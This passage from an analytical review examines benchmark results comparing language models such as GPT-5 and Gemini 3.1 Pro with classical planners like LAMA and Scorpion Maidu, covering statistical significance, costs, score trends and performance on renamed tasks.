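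| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern with several robots | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 | Maidu |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by lift | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | Maidu |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 | Maidu |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | Maidu |

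GPT-5 and LAMA nearly tied overall because GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner but 49 fewer in five other domains. In Floortile, each solved ten tasks, including three that the other did not. Across all eight domains, at least 105 tasks were therefore solved by one and not the other.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Maidu split the domains much as GPT-5 and LAMA did. Gemini leads in Childsnack and Spanner, where GPT-5 was far ahead of LAMA, and in Blocksworld and Floortile. LAMA had beaten GPT-5 by 6 to 20 tasks in Blocksworld and four other domains, and Maidu leads in those four.

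Because VAL can check any plan, a user could also run a planner and a model on the same task and keep whichever plan is valid. Between them, GPT-5 and LAMA solved at least 257 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved alone.

In the first version, the models also wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps. If errors are independent, a model needs a success rate of about 99.86 per cent per step to have an even chance of completing a 500-step plan. A rate of 87 per cent per step would account for GPT-4's PlanBench score.

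Some accounts of the study overstate this achievement. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) calls the study a "significant turning point" and credits frontier models with solving Blocksworld tasks of up to 477 blocks, with plans of more than 1,194 steps. Those figures are the size of the largest task in the set and the length of the longest plan that LAMA found. GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the Blocksworld tasks.

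### How much a lead of 11 tasks means

A score on 360 tasks is only an estimate of how a solver would do on all tasks of the same kind. If a solver succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2.5 percentage points for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Maidu. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points (13 tasks).

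The 11-task lead is therefore slightly less than one standard error. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference runs from Maidu being 14 tasks ahead to Gemini 3.1 Pro being 36 ahead. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in more than a third of such comparisons. The 18-task lead over DecStar is also weak evidence, at 1.4 standard errors. The leads over LAMA and GPT-5 are more than three standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

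Both solvers faced the same tasks, but this calculation treats their scores as if each had faced its own random set. A paired test would account for this. It leaves out the tasks that both solve or both fail, which don't show which solver is better, and counts only the tasks that exactly one solves. If there are d of these and the solvers are equally good, each is like a coin toss, and the standard error of the lead is √d. A lead of 11 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold only if d were about 31 or less.

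That could happen if both solvers failed on mostly the same tasks, but their opposite strengths make it unlikely. GPT-5 and LAMA differ on at least 105 tasks. If Gemini 3.1 Pro and Maidu differ on as many, the standard error is at least ten tasks and the lead is still only about one standard error. A definite answer would require a list of the tasks each solver solved, but Corrêa and colleagues report only the number solved in each domain.

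Running each model only once adds another kind of noise, because a language model picks each token partly at random and may solve a task on one attempt but fail on the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 155 standard tasks in the first version of the study and 161 in the revised one. The sampling settings may explain part of the change, since the first version used the providers' defaults and the revised one used a low temperature, which makes a model's choices less random. But a difference of six tasks is also about what chance would produce. If a model had an even chance of solving each of 90 tasks and always got the same result on the rest, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of almost seven tasks. Running each model several times would show how much the scores vary by chance, and would cost little compared with developing the benchmark.

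The choice of domains matters more than either of these. Without Spanner, GPT-5 would have trailed LAMA by 29 tasks, and without Rovers it would have led by 21. If the eight domains were a random sample of all planning domains, the standard error of the total difference between the two solvers would be about 47 tasks. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of which solver did better on these domains than of which is the better planner in general.

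The comparison leaves out two of the Learning Track's ten domains, Ferry, in which a boat carries cars, and Satellite, in which satellites take images. Including them could have changed the order at the top. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) had already used the same eight domains because the planner in that study could not handle the other two, so the omission was unrelated to how well language models did on them. In 2023, LAMA earned 84 per cent of the possible points in Ferry and Satellite, compared with 51 per cent in the other eight. If each domain had added 45 tasks, Maidu would have overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro by solving 12 more of those 90 tasks than Gemini did. Language models might also do well in these two domains, so the order might have stayed the same.

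"Rival" is a fair word if it means that the best model solves about as many tasks as the best general planners in these domains. The results are too close to show that it is better. Two other papers are more reserved. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues) discusses the study's first version and concludes that models like GPT-5 can approach LAMA's coverage, but still do worse after renaming and need vastly more computation. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose authors include all three from the study, describes recent models as "competitive with classical planners" but adds that their plans still need external validation.

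### Hardware, cost and attempts

The planners and models used very different hardware. LAMA ran on one processor core, while DeepSeek R1, tested in the paper's first version, has 671 billion parameters and needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics-processor memory. The hardware behind GPT-5 and Gemini is not public. Corrêa and colleagues describe the models as orders of magnitude less efficient than specialised planners in hardware, energy and cost.

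The difference in memory overstates the cost of a single plan, because a server that holds a large model can answer many users at once. The experiments for the first version, which included the 360 renamed tasks, cost $100.47 with GPT-5, or about 14 cents per task and 28 cents per valid plan. With DeepSeek R1 they cost $9.13, or just over one cent per task and 4 cents per valid plan. A year earlier, o1-preview had cost 42 cents per task on problems with three to five blocks.

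Running a planner can cost about as much as using a language model if the planner uses all its time. At 30 minutes per task, 360 tasks take at most 180 core-hours, which would cost about $7 at an assumed rental price of four cents per core-hour. The same number of tasks costs about $5 with R1 and $50 with GPT-5. The planner's figure is an upper limit, because it stops as soon as it finds a plan and often needs only a fraction of its time. These prices may not reflect energy use, and they exclude the cost of training the model. The planner is still cheaper for most tasks it can solve, but on tasks it would fail after half an hour, a model may cost no more.

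The limits may have disadvantaged the planners on the largest tasks, where grounding alone can use up the 8 GiB of memory. Language model providers impose no comparable limit on their own servers. Planners could also have used many cores. More memory would help on tasks that are merely too large to ground, but more time would probably help less, because planning difficulty tends to grow exponentially with task size. Neither would help LAMA much in Spanner, because a heuristic that ignores delete effects doesn't account for each spanner working only once.

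The one-attempt rule disadvantages the models. A planner may examine millions of states before it returns a plan, whereas a model's first answer is final. A user with VAL could check each plan and ask again if it was invalid. A model with an even chance of solving a task on each attempt would succeed within two attempts three times out of four, at up to twice the cost. Time would rarely have prevented a second attempt. GPT-5 always answered within 30 minutes and Gemini 2.5 Pro within ten. Some of R1's answers to renamed tasks took longer than 30 minutes, and all of those were wrong.

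### Prior knowledge of the domains

The planners need no training or examples from a domain, whereas the models learned from text that probably includes many discussions of these eight domains. The prompt also names the domain, but leaving that line out would probably change little, since words like "stack" and "unstack" in the PDDL files are just as revealing. The renamed tasks, on which the models in the first version did worse, are a better test of how much this knowledge helps.

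Domain knowledge can help a great deal in planning. The competition's organisers wrote a special-purpose solver for each of the ten Learning Track domains to obtain reference plans. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write programs that solve every task in a domain, together with computer-checked proofs that they do. It succeeded for 12 of 13 domains. In Spanner, the strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and use a different one for each nut. Compared with programs like these, solving 245 of 360 tasks is a modest result. However, the models have a harder job because they must write out every action themselves, while a program can repeat a step hundreds of times without error.

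Earlier attempts to give general planners domain knowledge automatically were less successful. In the 2023 Learning Track, each system could train on a domain's training tasks using up to 24 hours and 32 GiB of memory. The winner, GOFAI, learned which actions were likely to be useful and grounded only part of each task. It earned 508.5 of 900 points, fewer than LAMA (517.6) and Stone Soup (574.1), neither of which had trained on the domains. Planners without prior domain knowledge were therefore not at an obvious disadvantage against the learning systems of the time.

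Planners are not entirely independent of the benchmarks either. Researchers have tested new heuristics on competition domains for decades and kept the ones that worked. A planner contains no rule about lifts or spanners, but its design reflects the kinds of problem its developers had in mind. This influence is much weaker than remembering a strategy, but it is another reason not to expect the same results in unfamiliar domains.

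A cleaner comparison would use domains that neither side could have encountered. Pereira and colleagues created three domains for their experiments, Orrery, Cisterns and Qubit Routing, which were not public beforehand. However, their language model wrote heuristics for a planner, not plans, so the results do not provide this comparison.

### What coverage leaves out

Because the study covers only satisficing planning, a model that puts every block on the table before rebuilding the towers gets the same credit as a planner that returns a plan half as long. Optimal planning is much harder, even in the same domains. Pereira and colleagues ran Scorpion, a leading optimal planner related to Maidu, for five minutes on each of the 900 test tasks in the full Learning Track, and it found optimal plans for 221. In Blocksworld it solved 11 of 90 tasks, whereas LAMA solved 28 of 45 in the satisficing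 study. In Miconic it solved 40 of 90, while LAMA solved all 45. The task sets and time limits differ, but not by enough to explain these gaps.

A language model could write an optimal plan without being able to show that no lower-cost plan exists. VAL cannot show this either, but an optimal planner such as Scorpion can, because it uses an admissible heuristic, which never overestimates the remaining cost, and expands states in an order that rules out lower-cost plans. Researchers could still measure how often a model's plans are optimal by comparing their costs with known optimal costs, but these are unknown for many of the largest tasks.

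### Models tested so far

The two versions of the study cover seven models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, DeepSeek R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Neither version includes a model from Anthropic. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results on this benchmark for Gemini 4, the GPT-6 series or Claude Fable and Mythos, and no independent replication. The comparison with planners therefore stops at Gemini 3.1 Pro, several releases behind the strongest models now available. Newer models may well have a clear lead over Maidu, but showing this would require new runs on the same tasks, ideally with several attempts per model and a published record of which tasks each one solved.

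## How fast the scores have risen

Corrêa and colleagues tested seven models released over about two years, so the models' scores on the 360 standard tasks also give a rough record of progress.

| Model | Release of the tested version | Long reasoning before the answer | Tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | No | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Uncertain | Yes | 157 |
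| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 161 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 205 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | November 2025 | Yes | 233 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | February 2026 | Yes | 245 |

Corrêa and colleagues call the rise in scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 "a striking upward trajectory". Scores have risen, but how fast they appear to have risen depends on which models are compared and how large the tasks are.

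### The missing OpenAI models

GPT-5 solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1, which came out less than four months earlier. The difference doesn't measure four months' progress, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.1 does not. OpenAI had been selling reasoning models since September 2024, but the series leaves out o1-preview (released that month), the full o1 (December), o3-mini (January 2025) and o3 (April, two days after GPT-4.1).

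The prompt probably widened the gap. It ends with "Provide only the plan for the given instance", so GPT-4.1 had to write its first action without any working, while GPT-5 could do hidden reasoning first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that reasoning first can make a large difference even on a much simpler task, in which the model looks up a number for each word in a list and adds the numbers up. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle four words when told to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, handled more than 100.

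*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025), a smaller study, fills part of the gap in the OpenAI series. It tested nine models on 93 tasks from five older competition domains.

| Solver | Release | Tasks solved (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 39 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | December 2024 | 22 |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | January 2025 | 33 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 59 |
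| o3-mini | January 2025 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking | February 2025 | 59 |
| LAMA, 10 minutes per task | 2011 | 91 |

These tasks are small, with LAMA's plans averaging 40 actions, so o1's score of 59 can't be converted into a score out of 360. It suggests, though, that much of OpenAI's improvement came before GPT-5. o1 solved all 20 Blocksworld tasks, and it would very probably have beaten GPT-4.1's score of 20 out of 360 on the larger benchmark. If so, OpenAI's scores in order of release would rise with o1, fall with GPT-4.1 and rise again with GPT-5.

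Reasoning may not explain the whole difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 either. In the smaller study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved only five more tasks with reasoning, and Gemini 2 Flash solved 11 more. Both gains may understate the value of reasoning. Goebel and Zips asked every model to describe its approach first and justify each action, so even the versions without a thinking mode did some reasoning in writing. Claude also had little room to improve in Blocksworld and the elevator domain, where it already solved 36 of 40 tasks. Running o3 on the 360 tasks would help show how much of GPT-5's lead came from reasoning rather than other improvements.

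### The uncertain date of the DeepSeek score

The model listed as DeepSeek R1 may not have been R1. Corrêa and colleagues requested it under the name "deepseek-reasoner", which DeepSeek has used for several models. According to the company's *Change Log* (2026), the name referred to the original R1 from 20 January 2025, an updated R1 from 28 May, V3.1 from 21 August, V3.1-Terminus from 22 September, V3.2-Exp from 29 September and V3.2 from 1 December. From V3.1 onwards, it referred to the thinking mode of a general model.

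GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and the first version of the study appeared in November. If the DeepSeek runs took place between those dates, only those in the first two weeks would have used an R1 model, the May update.

The score of 157 cannot go on a timeline without the date of the runs. If it belongs to the original R1, a model from January 2025 was already about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 solved 48 more tasks when it came out over six months later. If it belongs to V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek was 48 tasks behind a model that OpenAI had released about seven weeks earlier.

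### Google's three models

The three Google models form the most consistent series because all of them reason before they answer. Gemini 3 Pro solved 72 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, far more than chance could explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved another 12, a gain of less than one standard error.

The pace depends on which release date is used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out as a preview in March 2025 and in a stable version in June. Google's models gained about 14 tasks a month from June up to Gemini 3 Pro, or about nine a month counting from March. Over the next three months they gained four a month, but this is not clear evidence of a slowdown. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the total gain in those three months runs from a loss of about 14 tasks to a gain of about 38, so it includes both no progress and a pace close to the earlier one.

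### Twenty-five years of classical planners

Lequen and colleagues measured the progress of classical planners by running 29 of them, from every competition between 1998 and 2023, on the same modern processors. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task, and the tasks came from 42 domains. The table lists each planner that set a new record.

| Competition | Planner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
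| 1998 | BlackBox2 | 42 |
| 2000 | FF | 537 |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 |
| 2011 | LAMA, revised version | 781 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 |

FF held its record for eight years. Between 2000 and 2023 the best total rose by 77 per cent, or about 18 tasks a year. All the planners ran on the same hardware, so these gains come from better algorithms alone. People who used planners over those years also benefited from faster computers.

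Some older planners still beat newer ones in certain domains. In Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, System R, from 2000, solves all 30 tasks, while almost no other planner solves more than 20. In Satellite, SimPlanner, from 2002, solves roughly twice as many tasks as recent planners.

The largest jump, from 42 to 537 in two years, is steeper than the one from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. FF was a major advance, but the choice of tasks exaggerates it. Many of the original competition tasks are now too easy to show differences between good planners, so Lequen and colleagues used larger ones from Autoscale. This program, described in *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning* (Torralba, Seipp and Sievers, 2021), selects tasks of suitable difficulty, partly based on how current planners perform. Most of its tasks were far too hard for the planners of 1998. Smaller tasks would have raised those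 planners' scores but made modern planners harder to tell apart.

Plotting these totals and the language models' scores on one axis would be misleading, even as percentages. The tasks differ in domain and size, and Lequen and colleagues left out the domains introduced in 2023. They also held the hardware fixed, while each new language model may have had more computing power for training and for answering.

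Three planners appear in both studies, and their scores show no fixed rate for converting one study's count into the other's. DecStar solves 20 more tasks than the revised LAMA in the historical study and 23 more than LAMA on the 360-task benchmark. Scorpion Maidu solves 94 more than DecStar in the historical study but only seven more on the 360-task benchmark.

A comparison on the same 360 tasks is fairer. Maidu solves 30 more of them than LAMA's revision for the 2011 competition, after twelve years of planner development, while Google's models gained 84 between June 2025 and February 2026. The models' scores rose much faster, but they were catching up on problems that planners could often already solve, which is probably easier than extending the state of the art. Running all 29 historical planners on the 360 tasks would put both histories on the same scale. It would take at most 5,220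 core-hours, or about $200 at four cents per core-hour.

### How coverage depends on task sizes

Coverage counts the tasks a solver completes, so it depends on how the task sizes are spread as well as on the solver's ability. Suppose a solver can handle every plan up to a certain length and none beyond it. The next table gives its score on three imaginary sets of 45 tasks. In the first set, the plan lengths are evenly spaced from 20 to 900 steps. In the second, they cover the same range, but each is about 9 per cent longer than the one before. In the third, they all lie between 210 and 390 steps.

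| Longest plan the solver can handle | Evenly spaced lengths | Lengths growing by a constant factor | Lengths from 210 to 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 5 | 19 | 0 |
| 200 steps | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| 400 steps | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| 800 steps | 40 | 43 | 45 |

The solver's ability doubles from row to row in all three cases. When the lengths are evenly spaced, its score roughly doubles too, which looks like accelerating progress. When the lengths grow by a constant factor, it solves eight more tasks each time, which looks like steady progress. On the last set, its score stays at zero until a single doubling in ability makes it perfect.

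*IPC 2023* (Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, 2023) lists 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard test tasks for each domain of the 2023 Learning Track, so the 360 new tasks should include about 120 of each. Task sizes vary widely. In their earlier work on heuristics, Corrêa and colleagues report that the largest of the easy training tasks in Blocksworld had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488.

A solver that completed all the easy and medium tasks but none of the hard ones would score about 240. Gemini 3 Pro scored just below that and Gemini 3.1 Pro just above it, so the smaller gain between them may partly reflect a step up in task size. However, real solvers don't always finish one difficulty level before solving tasks from the next. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks, including the hard ones, but only 14 in Rovers, fewer than the number of easy tasks.

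### Small errors and long plans

Coverage is also sensitive to small changes in reliability. With independent errors and a success rate of p per step, a solver completes a plan of L steps with probability p^L. The plan length at which it succeeds half the time is

L = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If each step succeeds independently 99 per cent of the time, a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a plan of about 69 steps without error. At 99.9 per cent, that length rises to about 693 steps. When the success rate per step, p, is high, the length is close to 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues use a general form of this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

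Under the model, a small change in the success rate per step on the evenly spaced set above could produce a jump like the one from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. A solver with a success rate of 98.3 per cent per step would complete between 5 and 6 per cent of the tasks, which is GPT-4.1's share of the real benchmark. At 99.86 per cent it would complete about 57 per cent, which is GPT-5's share. An improvement of less than two percentage points per step would therefore produce a tenfold increase in solved tasks. The true per-step rates are unknown, because the real tasks have different lengths and errors are not independent.

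The PlanBench results already contradicted the assumption of a constant error rate. GPT-4 did not consistently do better on shorter tasks, and o1-preview's success rate fell faster with length than that assumption predicts.

Sinha and colleagues found one reason for such rapid declines. They gave models one word at a time and asked for the running total after each. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was almost always right on the first word, but within 15 words it had made at least one mistake in more than half of the runs. The models' error rate rose as they went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, later answers became less accurate. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer, even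 when every earlier total was wrong. Among the models in the series on the 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 are therefore the most likely to have been affected.

Errors can also accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. In planning, these tokens might occur where a solver has to make a real choice. If a plan of 1,000 steps has 20 such points, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, and the other steps are safe, the plan succeeds 82 per cent of the time. With the same risk at all 1,000 steps, it would almost never succeed. Solvers can also find and repair mistakes in a reasoning trace before they write the final plan, which the formula does not account for.

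All the steps of a plan, and even plans for different tasks in the same domain, depend on the same strategy, so failures come in groups. In the Spanner domain, for example, each spanner works only once, and a solver that doesn't account for this will fail most of the tasks. Fixing that one error can improve its plans for every Spanner task and raise the score by dozens of tasks.

Careless slips are probably not the main cause of GPT-5's failures. On the addition task, it could add up 2,176 numbers in one answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors at each step are independent, GPT-5's error rate was about 0.01 per cent per step. At that rate it would complete a plan of 1,438 steps, the longest that LAMA found, 86 per cent of the time. Yet it failed on 155 of the 360 planning tasks. Choosing the right actions, or keeping track of hundreds of objects,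 must be much harder for it than updating one total. GPT-5 also solved only 44 more planning tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it could add 18 times as many numbers. Addition may be unusually easy, since a model can in theory add many of the numbers in parallel.

### Claims about speed

The scores support the claim that language models went from failing nearly all of these tasks to solving about two-thirds of them in roughly two years. GPT-4, a better model than GPT-3.5, was already available in January 2024, but it would probably have failed almost all of the tasks too, since GPT-4.1, a later and generally stronger model, solved only 20.

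The scores do not support estimating a doubling time for planning ability. As the imaginary task sets show, a doubling of coverage can reflect very different improvements, and a doubling time can't be calculated from a score of zero. The scores also can't show whether progress sped up with reasoning models, because the series has no model between January 2024 and early 2025 and omits OpenAI's first reasoning models.

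Forecasts from the series are just as unreliable. If Google's models kept gaining tasks at their average pace from June 2025 to February 2026, they would solve all 360 in about January 2027. At their pace over the last three months of that period, they would take until mid-2028. A single improvement that helps in several domains could also bring a model to 360 sooner, after which the benchmark could not measure further progress.

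## Planning problems with the names changed

The scores in the previous section come from tasks with informative names such as "unstack" and "clear". To find out how much the models depend on such words, Corrêa and colleagues also tested the models on all 360 tasks with the names replaced by random strings, which researchers call obfuscation. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks than before, and DeepSeek R1 solved 64 fewer. Models may do worse because they no longer recognize problems they had seen before, but that is only one possible reason for such a drop.

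### Why renaming is a fair test

Suppose a function f gives every action, predicate and object a new name and never uses the same name twice. Applying an action only involves checking whether some facts are in the state, adding facts and removing facts. It therefore makes no difference whether the renaming happens before or after the action:

f(Result(S, o)) = Result(f(S), f(o)).

A sequence of actions therefore solves the original task exactly when the renamed sequence solves the renamed task. The shortest plan has the same length in both tasks, and dead ends occur at corresponding states. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) use this property in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* to separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of reading its description.

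Classical planners ignore the meaning of names, so renaming should not change their scores. A planner that breaks ties alphabetically might explore states in a different order, but this would be a side effect of its implementation. Some learned planners also ignore the meaning of names. *GADAR* (2026) describes one whose developers run an automatic test after every change to its task representation to check that a task and its renamed copy produce identical input. Language models have no such guarantee because they receive the names as text.

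Obadinma and Zhu (2026) argue in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* that renaming can separate two solvers that get the same score with the standard names, one that tracks the state and one that relies on word associations, such as "holding" usually following "picking up". The drop in score after renaming measures how much a solver relies on names, but not what it uses them for.

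### One action in four forms

The table shows Blocksworld's unstack action with its standard names and three kinds of replacement.

| | Standard | Misleading words | Random strings | Letter-number codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | unstack(x,y) | feast(x,y) | xavirm(x,y) | a_3(x,y) |
| Preconditions | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty | craves(x,y), province(x), harmony | gszswg(x,y), adohre(x), jqlyol | p_0(x,y), p_1(x), p_2 |
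| Add effects | holding(x), clear(y) | pain(x), province(y) | ivbmyg(x), adohre(y) | p_3(x), p_1(y) |
| Delete effects | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty | craves(x,y), province(x), harmony | gszswg(x,y), adohre(x), jqlyol | p_0(x,y), p_1(x), p_2 |

The misleading words come from Mystery Blocksworld. The random strings come from *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), and the codes follow the pattern used in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026).

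Replacing names with misleading words removes a helpful meaning and adds a wrong one. Random strings have no meaning, but they usually take up several tokens, while a common word is often a single token. Codes are short, and their first letter still shows whether they stand for an action or a predicate, but they are easy to confuse with one another. Belcamino and colleagues warn that changes in score may partly reflect how the text is split into tokens rather than the loss of meaning.

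### Results on the competition tasks

Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of actions, predicates and objects with random strings. Each cell shows how many of a domain's 45 tasks a model solved, first with standard names and then with random strings.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 35 → 39 | 21 → 12 | 28 → 25 | 19 → 3 |
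| Childsnack | 44 → 40 | 41 → 31 | 38 → 33 | 41 → 29 | 33 → 28 |
| Floortile | 25 → 18 | 26 → 13 | 10 → 3 | 4 → 2 | 5 → 0 |
| Miconic | 36 → 35 | 31 → 23 | 35 → 28 | 20 → 10 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | 16 → 15 | 11 → 13 | 14 → 10 | 6 → 6 | 9 → 5 |
| Sokoban | 15 → 14 | 14 → 11 | 15 → 7 | 11 → 6 | 10 → 0 |
| Spanner | 45 → 44 | 45 → 45 | 45 → 38 | 31 → 41 | 38 → 34 |
| Transport | 30 → 34 | 30 → 28 | 27 → 21 | 20 → 23 | 16 → 9 |
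| **Total (of 360)** | 245 → 231 | 233 → 203 | 205 → 152 | 161 → 142 | 157 → 93 |
| **Change** | −5.7% | −12.9% | −25.9% | −11.8% | −40.8% |

GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the standard tasks but none of the renamed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 renamed tasks, still only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu. GPT-5 matched LAMA on the standard tasks but solved 52 fewer than LAMA on the renamed ones.

Models that solve more of the standard tasks do not always lose less when the names are changed. GPT-5 solved 44 more standard tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 10 more renamed ones, so its advantage on the standard tasks evidently depended largely on the names.

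The drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro may be partly due to chance. Its net loss of 14 tasks is significant at the 5 per cent level, under the paired test used in the comparison with planners, only if the result changed on at most 51 tasks. The domain scores show that it changed on at least 22, but the exact number is unknown. Some variation is normal, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's total differed by six tasks between two runs with the same names. The drops for GPT-5 and R1 are far too large to be explained by chance.

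Some scores rose after renaming. Gains of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner tasks with random strings as names than with the standard names. One possible reason is that unfamiliar names make a model reason for longer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks, and some of its traces reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. The extra computation partly made up for the loss of the original names, so the small drop in its score understates how much those names helped it. But with a higher limit, it might have solved some of the tasks it no longer solved after the renaming.

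### Renaming some of the names

Debnath and colleagues varied how many names they replaced. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older Alibaba model without a separate reasoning mode, five versions of the same 40 small Blocksworld tasks. The model solved 27 tasks with the standard names, 25 with a quarter of the predicate and action names replaced by meaningless tokens, 19 with half replaced, 15 with three-quarters replaced, and 16 with all of them replaced.

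With only 40 tasks, the differences between neighbouring steps could be due to chance, but the overall decline is probably real. The model attempted a plan every time, and the additional failures came from badly written actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold. Renaming therefore made the model worse at applying the rules, even though the prompt still stated them all.

### Twenty sets of names for the same tasks

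Kharlapenko and colleagues tested how much the choice of new names matters. They gave QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, 300 Blocksworld tasks with four blocks each. It solved 96 per cent with the standard names. They then tried 15 sets of new names, and later five more. The table shows a selection.

| New names for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
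| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast (Mystery Blocksworld) | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
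| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

Excluding the random strings, which are a special case, scores on the original 15 sets ranged from 5 to 48 per cent (the paper's text gives the upper end as 47) and averaged 25. Even if each score came from only 100 tasks, its standard error would be at most five percentage points, so chance does not explain most of this range. A researcher who happened to choose the gardening words would have concluded that QwQ could hardly plan without familiar names, although it solved almost half the tasks with "whisper" and "banish". Results from a single set of names, including Mystery Blocksworld, are therefore at best a rough guide to how well a model plans without familiar names.

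Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that related words are hardest because they form a coherent alternative story that is hard for the model to ignore. The gardening and legal words fit this explanation. So does the set in which "release" means picking up and "grasp" means putting down, almost the reverse of their usual meanings. The cooking words fit less well, because they are just as coherent but their score is slightly above average.

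The invented words are more informative because "flixate" and "grample" have no meaning that could mislead the model. It still solved only 29 per cent of the tasks, so most of the fall from 96 per cent must have come from something other than misleading meanings, such as missing hints or unfamiliar text. Misleading meanings probably account for the further drop to 5 per cent in the worst cases.

QwQ's traces were also much longer on Mystery Blocksworld, averaging about 16,200 tokens compared with about 3,600 on standard tasks. The experiments capped the whole sequence at 24,576 tokens, so some failures may have been unfinished attempts.

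### How the model's internal encodings change

Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined QwQ's internal representations while it worked. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, each of which represents the token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector for "attack" depends on the surrounding text as well as on the word itself, so if the model learns from the rules that "attack" means picking up a block, the vector should reflect that.

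The researchers recorded the vectors for each action name at regular points in the traces and averaged them over many traces. They then subtracted the average over all four actions to isolate what was specific to each action. They compared the resulting vectors across different sets of names using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

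As the model reasoned, its vectors for the same action under different names became more alike. For example, the vectors for "attack" in one version gradually came to resemble those for "illuminate" in another. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model typically moved from examining single actions to building sequences. The vectors also grew closer to those from tasks with standard names, which themselves changed during reasoning. Three other reasoning models showed the same general pattern.

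The vectors for different actions moved apart over the same period, partly for an arithmetic reason. After the subtraction, the four action vectors add up to zero, so a vector that moves towards one of them must, on balance, move away from the other three.

The convergence does not depend on training for reasoning. When the researchers fed QwQ's traces to its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, the vectors converged similarly, but slightly more slowly. Yet the base model solved none of the Mystery tasks when it had to write its own answers. Reading a good explanation of what "attack" does was evidently enough to change the encoding. QwQ's advantage was being able to write such an explanation and use it.

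### Adding later encodings at an early stage

To test whether the encodings help the model to plan, Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from late in successful traces and added them early in other traces. Whenever an action or predicate name appeared between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced its vector h at one layer with

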